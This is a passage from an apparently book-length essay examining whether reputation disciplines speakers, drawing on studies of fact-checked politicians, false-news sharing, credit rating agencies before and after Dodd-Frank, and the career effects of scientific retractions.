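The warning cut the combined rate by about 55%, but the counts are small. A third of the legislators got the warning, so if it had no effect, about nine of the 27 legislators counted in that rate would have been among them, instead of five. Nyhan and Reifler report a p-value of 0.028 for the combined measure, but they used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. Doubling the p-value to allow for the possibility that the letters backfired gives 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. On PolitiFact ratings alone, the difference was not significant even with the one-sided test.

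The study's design is more convincing than its numbers. The placebo group did no better than the legislators who received no letter, so being studied does not explain the difference. Nor did the warned legislators say less in public, since they got as much press coverage as the others and had websites of about the same size. Some of them presumably threw the letters away unread. If half did, the effect on the rest was twice as large as the one shown in the table.

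A more serious problem is that the study counted criticism rather than false claims. A legislator can avoid criticism by checking her facts or by no longer saying anything definite enough to check. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge this and leave it to later research.

It is also unclear whether the letters worked through fear. A letter about politicians who lie might just remind a legislator that she doesn't want to be one. *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of reducing false news on Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections, including fact-checks, and found that simply making users aware of misinformation was the most effective. If reminders can have that effect, conscience may explain some of the apparent deterrence among the legislators.

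### What Italian politicians did next

*Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) describes an experiment in Italy that answers the question about vagueness. The researchers followed 55 middle-ranking members of parliament for sixteen weeks in 2021 and collected all their statements reported by the main news agencies. In ten of those weeks, they randomly chose one politician who had made a false statement the week before, then randomly chose one of that politician's false statements. Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checker, published a check of the statement on the Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. It agreed not to check anyone else in the sample during the study.

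The politicians who went through this made fewer false statements afterwards, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. But they made no more true statements than before. They spoke a little less overall, and a larger share of their statements was impossible to verify.

These politicians could easily avoid fact-checking by being vague, since most of what they said already couldn't be checked. Mattozzi and colleagues gathered 62,918 statements across this experiment, a pilot and a further set of observations, and only 2,257 of them (3.6%) could be checked. About a fifth of those were false.

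Only ten politicians were fact-checked in the main experiment, so the estimate is fragile too. Some improvement was also to be expected without fact-checking, since anyone picked after a bad week will probably have a better one next. Mattozzi and colleagues tested for this with politicians who had also made a false statement that week but were not drawn for fact-checking. These politicians also improved, but by less than half as much as those who were fact-checked.

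Mattozzi and colleagues favour the explanation that each further bad rating harms a politician more than the last. Ignorance of the facts explains the results less well, because politicians with a bad rating from the previous year also responded. Knowing that fact-checkers were active was also not enough to change behaviour. The researchers ran video advertisements of each check in the two postcodes around parliament, where other politicians could easily have seen them, but party colleagues of the politician in the video showed no sign of becoming more careful. This is somewhat at odds with the American result, in which a reminder seemed to be enough. Perhaps politicians feel more threatened by a letter addressed to them than by a video about somebody else.

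### What people charge to share a false story

Politicians may be unusually sensitive about their reputations. In *Why do so few people share fake news?*, Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020) tried to measure the same worry in money among ordinary social media users. They showed 469 people a dozen false news stories and asked how much they would have to be paid for their contacts to see each one. The choices were nothing, $10, $100, or $1,000 and up. Some participants imagined posting the story from their own account, and others imagined an anonymous account posting it.

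About two thirds wanted at least $10 to post a typical false story with no political slant, and nearly as many wanted that much for one that favoured their own party. They asked for less when the account was anonymous, and reputation can explain only that difference. The rest of the price has other causes. For instance, people may not want their friends to believe nonsense, whoever posts it.

A smaller follow-up with 142 people used both true and false stories about Covid-19. On average, 71% wanted payment to post a false story and 56.5% wanted it to post a true one, which suggests that much of the price is for the bother or embarrassment of posting any news. Anonymity clearly lowered the price for false stories but had no clear effect on the price for true ones, as one would expect if people fear for their reputation for accuracy in particular.

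No money changed hands and nobody posted anything, so the prices people named may be a poor guide to what they would actually share. The threat also did not affect everyone. In the larger experiment, 9% of those asked about their own account would have shared every false story for free, and they accounted for over a third of all the zero prices.

The others were right to worry, at least about strangers. In two earlier experiments, Altay and colleagues had people rate their trust in an unfamiliar source on a seven-point scale. One false story after three true ones lowered trust by about a point, while one true story after three false ones raised it by only 0.3. The invented listener in the first section, who lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, is therefore fairly realistic. Even when all the stories suited the reader's politics, the false one lowered trust by nearly a point.

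### Voters who accept the correction and stay

Those readers had no history with the source, and voters who already like a politician are much less likely to punish false claims. Before the 2016 presidential election, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, showed people true and false statements from Donald Trump's campaign, then confirmed the true ones and corrected the others. They concluded that people use political figures as a shortcut for deciding what is true, but do not necessarily require them to be truthful in return for support. According to PsyPost's *Study shows information sources affect voters*, Republicans rated the believability of his false statements at about six out of ten when they knew the statements were his, and about 4.5 when they did not. His name made false claims more credible to them, which is roughly the opposite of what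 a reputation for accuracy should do.

*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same split in eight experiments during the last two months of the 2020 campaign. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, but their effects on attitudes were "minuscule". *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* later withdrew the claim that the gain in accuracy was still detectable after more than two weeks, though the finding at one week stands. In such cases, a fact-check corrects the beliefs of the people who see it for a while but has little effect on the speaker.

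However, fact-checks can damage a politician's reputation, even if the effect can't be counted on. *The Reputational Penalty* (Ausubel, Davies and Porter, 2025) reports three studies on abortion, a subject on which one would expect loyalties to be especially hard to shift. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate and lowered their opinion of the politicians who had spread the false claims.

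A legislator could have reason to care about a letter even if voters often forgive false claims. She probably did not mainly fear losing the next election, because the average legislator in Nyhan and Reifler's study had won about 72% of the vote last time. But her party's leaders could pass her over, and a rival for higher office could use a bad rating in an advertisement. Nyhan and Reifler also chose state legislators because reporters seldom write about them, so one bad story is a large part of what anyone reads about them. Presidential candidates get so much coverage that a single rating attracts little notice. A pollster for one presidential candidate may well have been making a sensible calculation when he announced in 2012, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers."

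### When having to explain oneself helps

Legislators answer to several audiences, and not all of them want accuracy. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on how people think when they expect to justify themselves to others. They found that accountability did not reliably improve thinking. People who knew what their audience wanted to hear tended to move towards it, while those who had already committed themselves tended to put their effort into defending what they had said.

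People who expected to justify their views were most likely to think carefully and self-critically under rather demanding conditions. They had to learn that they would be questioned before they formed an opinion, and they had to be unsure of the audience's views. The audience had to be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about accuracy and how people reached their judgement than about which conclusion they reached.

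A fact-checker meets several of these conditions, but a rally of supporters meets hardly any, because the politician knows what they want to hear. The more she has to lose by displeasing them, the stronger her reason to say it, true or not. Asako, Kamijo and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback*, reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of people passing on news from sources of uncertain quality. In the model, feedback from readers teaches people with bad sources to stop sharing, but more fake news spreads when people share to protect or improve their reputation than when they care about accuracy.

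Timing also matters. In *Perverse downstream consequences of debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) publicly replied with fact-check links to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. Those users then shared lower-quality and more partisan news. They may have become defensive in the way Lerner and Tetlock describe, or the public rebuke may have shifted their attention from whether a story was true to how they looked.

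Yet the Italian politicians also received a public correction on Twitter after they had committed to a claim, and they made fewer false statements. The studies differ in too many ways to say for certain why. One plausible reason is that a politician expects Pagella Politica to still be there next month and journalists to read it, whereas a stranger who replies with a link has no further power over the person they corrected.

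### When the watcher leaves

Even in states with a PolitiFact affiliate, most legislators had little to fear from it. During the eleven weeks of Nyhan and Reifler's study, PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators, or one in 45. Among those who got no warning, 1.8% received a negative rating. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them made ten claims that deserved one. The chance of being caught on any given claim would then be about 0.18%, and the harm from a bad rating would have to be about 550 times the benefit of the claim before a purely self-interested legislator would avoid making it. Either the warned legislators thought a bad rating would be ruinous, or they overestimated the chance of getting one, or they were not motivated by self-interest alone.

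In *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, Stencel, Ryan and colleagues (2023) reviewed local fact-checking across the country and found that only a small percentage of politicians and officials ever had to answer for the accuracy of their claims.

Fact-checkers also need funding, and for some years Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, provided some of it. Meta paid outside organisations, including PolitiFact, to rate posts, and it showed posts they rated false to fewer people. In January 2025 it announced that it would end this programme in the United States and rely on notes written and rated by users, as X does. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports that the American programme had ended by 7 April that year.

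The loss of the programme reduced direct scrutiny of legislators less than it might seem, because Meta had generally exempted politicians' own posts. The checks it removed were on ordinary users who repeated politicians' claims. The indirect loss may be larger, because fact-checkers used the same staff and reputation to check politicians elsewhere, and they need income to keep doing so. Mattozzi and colleagues note that Pagella Politica, which is not backed by a newspaper, is funded mostly by international projects and by selling content and services to companies such as Facebook. A fact-checker that loses a customer of that size can afford to check fewer people, including those the customer never asked it to check.

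Neither experiment tested how politicians behave once a fact-checker is gone. Nyhan and Reifler reminded legislators of a fact-checker that was already there, and Mattozzi and colleagues compared politicians whom an existing fact-checker had just caught with others it might catch later.

A fact-checker can raise *p*, but it cannot fine a legislator or remove her from office, so *L* depends on whether voters, party leaders or rivals act on the rating. The 2012 letters carried no penalty themselves, so if they worked through fear, it was because PolitiFact had reporters in the state and the legislators believed that somebody who mattered would read the reporters' work.

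## Credit rating agencies: reputation offered in place of legal liability

A false statement may do a legislator little harm because she offers voters many things besides accuracy, but a credit rating agency sells almost nothing else. The three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, publish judgements of how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. When critics accuse them of laxity, they reply that laxity would ruin them. On this view, legal liability adds little discipline, because investors will desert a bad agency long before a court acts.

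### What AAA means, and who pays for it

A credit rating is a forecast expressed in letters. S&P's scale runs from AAA, for the safest debt, to D, for a borrower that has already defaulted. Ratings of BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and lower ones are "speculative", or junk. A single default doesn't prove a rating wrong, because safe borrowers sometimes fail. Readers can only check whether highly rated borrowers default less often than others over many years. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Frank Partnoy, 1999) cites a study in which 10% of Moody's top-rated debt defaulted between 1900 and 1943, compared with more than 40% of the debt in its highest speculative class.

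John Moody began selling ratings of railroad bonds to investors in 1909. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies started charging borrowers instead, partly because photocopiers let people read the rating books without buying them. This change also turned ratings into public claims, since the general public began to get them free of charge only then, according to *Credit Ratings* (2024).

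Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, put the typical fee for rating a new corporate bond at 0.04 to 0.05 per cent of the amount borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million issue. They also quote the law professor John Coffee, who told Congress that agencies charge in two stages. A borrower first pays to learn its likely rating, then pays again only if it wants the agency to issue that rating. If it doesn't, investors never hear about the rating.

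American law made it hard to sue over credit ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang explain in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) that the agencies successfully claimed ratings were opinions, which the First Amendment protects as free speech. To win, an investor had to prove that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate, and most lawsuits failed before trial. Rule 436(g) separately spared the agencies the liability that other experts take on when a company cites them in the documents for a new securities issue.

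### A name worth more than any fee

The agencies offered their reputations in place of legal liability. A borrower hires an agency because investors trust its ratings, and investors trust them because they have usually been right. *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* summarises the argument that the business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no fee could be worth risking it. Moody's earned $1.779 billion from ratings in 2007, so a $100,000 fee was about one part in 18,000 of its ratings revenue that year, which seems too little to justify selling a false AAA rating.

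The comparison is a little unfair, though, because it weighs one fee against the value of the whole firm, while an agency that relaxes its standards for an entire class of product collects many fees.

Partnoy disputed the assumption that customers would leave if ratings got worse. He noticed that since the mid-1970s ratings had become less informative while the agencies had prospered, and he blamed regulators. In 1936 American regulators told national banks to buy only bonds that at least two rating manuals classed as investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tied the capital that brokers must hold to ratings from agencies it recognised. Rules for money market funds and insurers followed. A fund manager who may not hold junk bonds needs a bond to be rated well, whether or not she believes the rating. Partnoy therefore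 said that the agencies sell "regulatory licenses", which are valuable even if the ratings are poor forecasts.

Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found that ratings from Dominion Bond Rating Service, a Canadian agency, had more influence on the interest borrowers paid after the SEC recognised the agency in 2003. Jeon and Lovo report that the change was largest around the line between investment grade and junk, where most of the rules apply. Recognition presumably did not improve the agency's analysis, so this is some direct evidence that ratings affect borrowing rates partly because regulations rely on them.

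This shows that the licence has value, though the forecast may have value too. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, argue that modern data cannot separate the two, because the rules attached to a rating could make it move prices even if it conveyed no information. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, support the agencies' argument about reputation with a model in which it keeps ratings sound even when borrowers pay for them. But like Partnoy, they blame the government's use of ratings, which they elsewhere call the industry's main problem. Thomas McGuire, a senior Moody's executive, also criticised that use, telling an SEC event in 1995 that it was a "chronic sickness" in the business. Partnoy thought this an odd complaint from a firm that profited from the rules, and guessed that Moody's expected to do well without them and feared more regulation.

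### When it pays to spend a good name

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, built a model to test the agencies' defence. In the model, investors face a single agency and do not know whether it is committed or opportunistic. A committed agency always publishes what it finds. An opportunistic one publishes whatever rating brings in the most money over time. The agency's reputation is the probability that investors attach to its being committed, so an opportunistic agency can build a good reputation by rating honestly for a while. The fee for a high rating rises with that reputation. A product with a low rating never reaches the market, so it earns the agency no fee.

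A cut-down version with invented numbers shows why the source of the agency's income matters. Let *F* be what an honest agency earns in a year from complex products and *O* what it earns from everything else that depends on its name. Suppose that half of the complex products it sees deserve a top rating. An agency that passes all of them doubles its income from them and gains an extra *F*. Investors catch it with probability *p*, and if they do, it loses all its income from the next year on. With δ as before, the value today of a unit of money due next period, all those future years are worth δ/(1 − δ) times one year's income. A lax year pays when

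*F* > *p* × δ/(1 − δ) × (*F* + *O*),

which is the same as

*F*/(*F* + *O*) > *p*δ/(1 − δ).

The left-hand side is the share of the agency's income that comes from complex products. If δ is 0.8 and *p* is 10%, the right-hand side is 0.4, so the agency stays honest until complex products bring in more than 40% of its income.

| | Complex products | Other ratings | Gain from a lax year | Expected loss |
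|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a boom | 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| During a boom | 150 | 80 | 150 | 92 |

The boom gives the agency more to lose, but its gain from lax ratings grows much faster. If investors catch it being lax, the agency loses its other ratings business, which has not grown.

The same calculation can account for Partnoy's objection. If regulation lets a disgraced agency keep three quarters of its income, the expected loss from lax ratings before the boom falls from 40 to 10, so they are profitable even then.

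In the full model of Mathis and colleagues, reputation similarly disciplines the agency only if a large enough part of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When those products are a major source of income, an opportunistic agency always has some probability of being lax. Once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings with certainty, because a trusted agency can charge the most for a high rating. The risk to investors from an opportunistic agency is therefore highest when its reputation is good.

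A real agency employs thousands of people and is neither wholly honest nor purely opportunistic, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the pressure than to its size. Jeon and Lovo survey other models in which reputation can fail in different ways. A new agency that must build a reputation quickly or close may issue ratings that barely reflect what it knows. An agency that is unsure of its findings and wants to look well informed may ignore them and publish what everybody already expects.

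### Mortgage securities before 2008

The most important complex products were securities made from home loans. A bank pooled the loans and sold claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. The junior tranche absorbed the first losses, so the senior one could be much safer than the loans themselves. Suppose two loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior tranche loses money only if both default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent, but close to 10% if the same fall in house prices would make both borrowers default. A AAA rating on the senior tranche was therefore mostly a claim about how likely borrowers were to default together.

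The agencies assumed that they mostly would not. Jeon and Lovo report that Fitch's model in 2007 assumed constantly rising house prices and would break down if prices fell by 2%. About 60% of structured products, the general name for such securities, were rated AAA, compared with under 1% of corporate bond issues. By December 2008, structured products accounted for more than $11 trillion of outstanding US bond market debt. After house prices fell, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches.

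The three agencies' combined rating revenue rose by 17% a year from 1998 to 2005, reaching $4.9 billion. Mathis and colleagues found that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities with a AAA rating rose over the eight years before they wrote, as their model predicts. But an agency that believed house prices could not fall would also have given too many AAA ratings. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew about the growing risks in the mortgage market, and that accurate ratings of high-risk securities would have gone against both firms' short-term interests. These findings make innocent error a less plausible explanation, though analysts can know about a risk without having any say over the ratings.

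In 2020 the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank outside the industry, defended the agencies by pointing out that even among mortgage securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This supports the order of the ratings more than their level, since securities can be ranked correctly even if all of them are riskier than their ratings imply. Many buyers of AAA securities wanted to know whether they would get their money back, and had little use for a ranking.

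Critics also accuse the agencies of reacting too late. All three still rated Lehman Brothers investment grade on the morning it declared bankruptcy. S&P had already responded to the general charge in 2007, saying it tried to "rate through the cycle", without lowering ratings for bad patches it could reliably expect to pass. That is a reasonable policy for a forecast meant to last several years. It is harder to reconcile with Moody's treatment of Greece, whose rating Moody's left unchanged from 2003 until late 2009 and then cut by nine notches in fifteen months.

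In the worked example, an agency loses everything if investors catch it. Jeon and Lovo observe, however, that the large agencies stayed very powerful after losing their reputations. The agencies lost a good deal of credibility but rather little business. The SEC had recognised ten agencies by 2010, but this had little effect on the dominance of the big three.

### Does it matter who pays?

The 1970s offer a better test of whether borrowers' fees inflate ratings than the crisis does, since everybody was borrowing too much at the time of the crisis. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P began in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged borrowers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings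 rose and the difference disappeared.

Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a change in the economy cannot easily explain this. S&P's ratings also rose only on bonds that Jiang and colleagues expected to bring higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where S&P had the most reason to be generous. The average increase was only about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the borrower's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, and S&P may have been too strict before. But that would not easily explain why its ratings rose only for the borrowers who would pay the highest fees or benefit most from a better rating.

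Competition can make ratings worse, even though it gives readers other sources to turn to when one is bad. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied Fitch's growth from 1995 to 2006 and found that Moody's and S&P gave higher and less informative ratings in industries where Fitch gained market share. Dimitrov and colleagues argue that competition reduces the future profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, so the agency loses less by damaging it. A simpler reason to expect this pattern is that borrowers choose the agency, so more choice helps them. The pattern isn't universal, however. When S&P began rating insurance companies, a market that A. M. Best had previously had to itself, it applied stricter standards than A. M. Best did.

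Borrowers can inflate ratings by choosing which ones to publish, even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model borrowers who collect several ratings and publish only the best. Suppose three agencies independently rate a difficult security as well as they can, and each is equally likely to come out one notch too high, exactly right, or one notch too low. The chance that at least one is too high is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. If the borrower publishes the highest of the three, investors see a rating that is two thirds of a notch too generous on average, although every agency believed its own rating. Agencies mostly agree about simple bonds, which leaves borrowers little to choose between, so the problem grows with the complexity of the security.

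Ratings shopping did happen with mortgage-related securities. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that agencies later downgraded tranches with a single rating more often than tranches with several. But more than 80% of the tranches they studied had two or three ratings, so Jeon and Lovo conclude that shopping was not pervasive. Where it does happen, no agency can correct it by rating more carefully, and an investor who carefully follows the agencies' published record is relying on ratings that borrowers selected.

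### When Congress raised the cost of being wrong

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation that made it easier to sue rating agencies. Investors now had to show that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation, rather than that it knew its rating was false. The act also let the SEC suspend an agency's recognition for a whole class of securities if its ratings of that class were inaccurate.

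The act also repealed Rule 436(g). The repeal would have made agencies liable as experts when a company included their ratings in the registration statement for a new issue, so the agencies refused to let companies include them. The market for new asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the repeal for structured products. The SEC left the repeal in place for corporate bonds, where it had little effect because of the agencies' refusal.

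The episode suggests that the agencies did not regard a risk to their reputations as close to equivalent to legal liability. They put their names to ratings every day, and according to the reputational argument, each rating already put the firm's future at risk. Still, one can sympathise with a forecaster who fears that a jury will judge a reasonable forecast by its outcome.

Dimitrov and colleagues studied 26,625 rating announcements for American corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012. Adjusted for the borrowers' finances, the odds of a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high after the act as before. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. A bond's price fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the act, and by 0.65% afterwards. The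 reaction to upgrades didn't change.

Their explanation is that an agency could expect the new penalties if a borrower it had called safe went bankrupt, but not if a borrower it had called risky repaid its debts. The easiest protection was to mark down doubtful cases, which takes no extra research. Investors understood this and gave the downgrades less weight. The effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and the two leading agencies had more future profit to protect. In those industries, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold.

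Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Before adjusting for borrowers' finances, ratings improved after the act and false warnings became less common, because the economy was recovering. Defaults were also so rare that nearly every speculative rating counts as a false warning, so the second finding partly repeats the first, although it held up with a two-year window and a stricter cut-off. Ratings also became more cautious after the 2001 recession, when there was no such law, though not especially where Fitch was weak.

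The muted reaction to downgrades is better evidence that ratings had become less informative, but it has another possible explanation. Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, and some had begun to do so before the data end. A downgrade that no longer forces funds to sell should move prices less, even if it is well founded. But that would not readily explain why the change was concentrated where Fitch was weak, so Dimitrov and colleagues' explanation remains more likely.

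*The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) reports that S&P's ratings of American state governments, by contrast, became higher and more stable after the act. Even for corporate bonds, the results do not justify removing liability altogether. A penalty for overly optimistic forecasts produced pessimism, but nobody has tried one that penalizes excessive optimism and excessive pessimism equally.

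### Still paid by the borrower

As another remedy, Dodd-Frank asked the SEC to study a system in which a board would choose the rating agency for each new structured product. The borrower would still pay the agency but could no longer pick it. By April 2014 the SEC had not set up such a system. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) write in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* that rating agencies are still typically paid by the firms they assess, despite long-standing concern about the conflict of interest.

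Some ratings are no longer public. In private credit, where investment funds and insurers lend directly to companies, a borrower may commission a rating that the agency shows only to the borrower and its chosen lenders. Outsiders cannot confront the agency with such a rating or compare it with another agency's rating of the same loan, as Jiang and colleagues did with bonds from the 1970s. Private ratings therefore lack even the limited check that publication places on the influence of the borrower's fee.

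Going back to charging investors would not completely solve the problem. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that when investors pay, a client's own position can bias the rating. An investor who already owns a bond has as much reason as the borrower to want it rated highly. Scrutiny from a company's other investors reduced the bias if they were sophisticated, presumably because they could recognize an inflated rating and had no reason to accept it.

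Reputation restrains a speaker when the people who discover its errors can take their money elsewhere. Investors discover a rating agency's errors, often by losing money, but they don't pay the agency, and many have investment guidelines that require them to keep using ratings. The borrower pays the agency and could withhold the fee, but usually doesn't object to a rating that is too high.

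## Retracted papers: what happens to scientists who correct the record

A scientist who withdraws a finding has less room for ambiguity than a rating agency that downgrades a bond. The agency need not say whether its first rating was a mistake or the borrower has got into trouble since. A scientific paper has named authors, databases keep a permanent record of it, and journals use a formal procedure, called retraction, to tell readers to stop relying on it. Some scientists report their own errors before anyone else does, so researchers can compare what happens to them with what happens to those who get caught.

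### How a journal withdraws a claim

A retracted paper usually stays available, with a notice giving the reason. The authors can request the retraction, the editors can impose it, or the two can agree on it, often after a reader has complained or a university has investigated. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics updates retraction guidelines* presents a workflow that draws on advice from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journal editors and publishers. Under this workflow, editors correct a small error that leaves the conclusions standing, and retract a paper when there is clear evidence that its findings are unreliable. Honest errors can also lead to a retraction followed by a corrected version of the same paper, an option that EditFast's *Corrections, retractions, and expressions of concern* attributes to the International Committee of Medical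 Journal Editors (ICMJE).

COPE describes retraction as mainly a way to correct the literature rather than to punish anyone, so the term covers both fraud and honest mistakes. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) sorted 4,578 retracted papers by reason and attributed about 24% to misconduct, 33% to plagiarism, 24% to mistakes and the rest to other or unclear reasons. These shares are consistent with *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016), which attributes more than half of 1,666 retractions to misconduct, including plagiarism. But a plagiarised result may well be true, and Memon and colleagues estimate that 30% to 50% of the plagiarism cases in their sample were self-plagiarism.

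How often scientists correct themselves is hard to measure. Among 1,250 retraction notices that Memon and colleagues read by hand, the authors had led 48% of the retractions. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, counted only cases in which the authors had reported the error to the journal, and found a share of 21.9%. The studies used different samples and also counted different things. Authors can request a retraction after somebody else has found the problem, so a request is poor evidence that they had found an honest mistake. For example, *Post retraction citations in context* describes a 2011 paper on brain scans that closely resembled an article other researchers had published two years earlier. The 2011 paper's authors asked for its retraction in 2014.

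### Owning up and getting caught

Lu and colleagues studied how a retraction affects an author's unretracted papers. They took 667 retracted papers and found 45,039 earlier papers by the same 1,737 authors. For each earlier paper, they searched a database of 26 million articles for two others from the same field and year with nearly the same pattern of citations before the retraction. If the citations diverged afterwards, the retraction was probably the reason.

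When somebody else had reported the problem, the authors' earlier papers each received 4.7% fewer citations a year than matched papers in the first two years, and 12.5% fewer after five years or more. When the authors had reported it themselves, their earlier papers had no statistically significant loss, and the best estimate for the long run was about zero, so these authors apparently kept their reputations. The retracted papers fared equally badly in both groups, losing more than 80% of their citations in the long run.

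The listener in the first section, who gave even odds that a source was good (wrong 10% of the time) or poor (wrong 40% of the time), can show why readers might respond like this. Suppose that good sources report their own errors half the time and poor ones only a tenth of the time, and that outsiders are equally likely to catch the errors that either kind keeps quiet about. If the source reports the error itself, the chance that it is good becomes

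(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.025 / 0.045 ≈ 56%,

which is slightly higher than before the error. If an outsider exposes it, the chance falls to 0.025 / 0.205, or about 12%.

However, Lu and colleagues point out that the errors authors report themselves may be more innocent. That alone could produce their result. Suppose that, whoever reports the problem, a retraction for misconduct reduces citations to the authors' earlier work by 10%, and a retraction for an honest mistake has no effect. If misconduct accounts for 10% of the self-reported cases and 70% of the others, the average loss will be 1% in the first group and 7% in the second, even if authors get no credit for reporting their own errors.

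The economists Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) looked at the reason for the retraction in *The Career Effects of Scandal*. They compared faculty members who had experienced a retraction with similar authors who had not, and found that citations to their earlier work fell by about 10% on average. They interpret the drop much as one would the listener's, as readers concluding that the earlier work had been mediocre all along. Eminent scientists lost more than their less distinguished colleagues, but only when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct. After honest mistakes, there was no evidence that eminence made a difference. (This is weaker than saying that honest mistakes cost nothing.)

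*The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019), by the same four researchers as *The Retraction Penalty*, compared scientists who had worked on the same retracted paper. The eminent ones lost few citations to their earlier work, while the less eminent ones lost many, especially if their co-author was famous. This seems to contradict the earlier finding about eminence, but both could be right. Readers may be hard on a famous scientist whose fraud is public knowledge, yet blame the unknown co-author when they can't tell who was at fault.

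### Leaving science, or staying in it

Losing a career is a harsher punishment than losing citations. Memon and colleagues followed 14,579 authors whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015, excluding anyone with more than one retraction. Among the authors who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before.

That figure excludes everyone who was still publishing in 2020, so it is not the share of all authors who quit, but the study's discussion section repeats it without that qualification. It also includes people who stopped publishing in the year before the retraction, who may have left because of an investigation but could not have left because of the notice. Authors within three years of their first paper were much more likely to leave. However, many young researchers leave anyway, and the data do not distinguish a doctoral student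 who takes a job in industry from one whose career ended because of a scandal.

Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 authors who had a retraction with others who had none but were similar in gender, discipline, institution and early record. Those with a retraction left sooner. In a separate statistical model, the rate of leaving was nearly six times as high from the year of the retraction onwards (a coefficient of about 1.75). Some of that increase is presumably due to whatever went wrong before the retraction rather than to the notice.

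The gap between the two groups was wider when the retraction had attracted more attention online. About three quarters of the papers had no recorded online mentions in the six months on either side of the retraction. Publicity may drive people out, but the worst frauds also get the most publicity, so it is hard to know how much of the gap the attention caused.

Over the five years after a retraction, 2,348 authors who continued publishing kept more of their old collaborators and found more new ones than matched authors without a retraction. The collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive, though this difference was not clear among authors who had made honest mistakes. Memon and colleagues suggest that other scientists may support someone who did the right thing, or that an author who has withdrawn a paper may become more careful and so more attractive to work with. The result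 could also arise because retractions drive out authors with the weakest networks, which would make those who remain look well connected compared with authors who never had a retraction.

The larger networks appeared after both author-led and journal-led retractions, which is not what one would expect if colleagues gave great credit for owning up. Then again, author-led retractions include requests that authors made once the problem was already known. It would be more informative to compare similar honest errors, some of which the authors had reported and some of which others had found. (Makovi and AlShebli disclose that they took up the subject after a retraction of their own.)

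### Papers that outlive their retraction

Retraction protects readers better than silently deleting a web page, since the notice stays where the paper was. *Self-correction in science* reports that retraction cuts citations by more than half, leaving about two a year on average. But many scientists who still cite the paper seem not to know about the retraction, or at least don't mention it. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. The brain-scan paper received 14 further citations, none of which flagged it as retracted.

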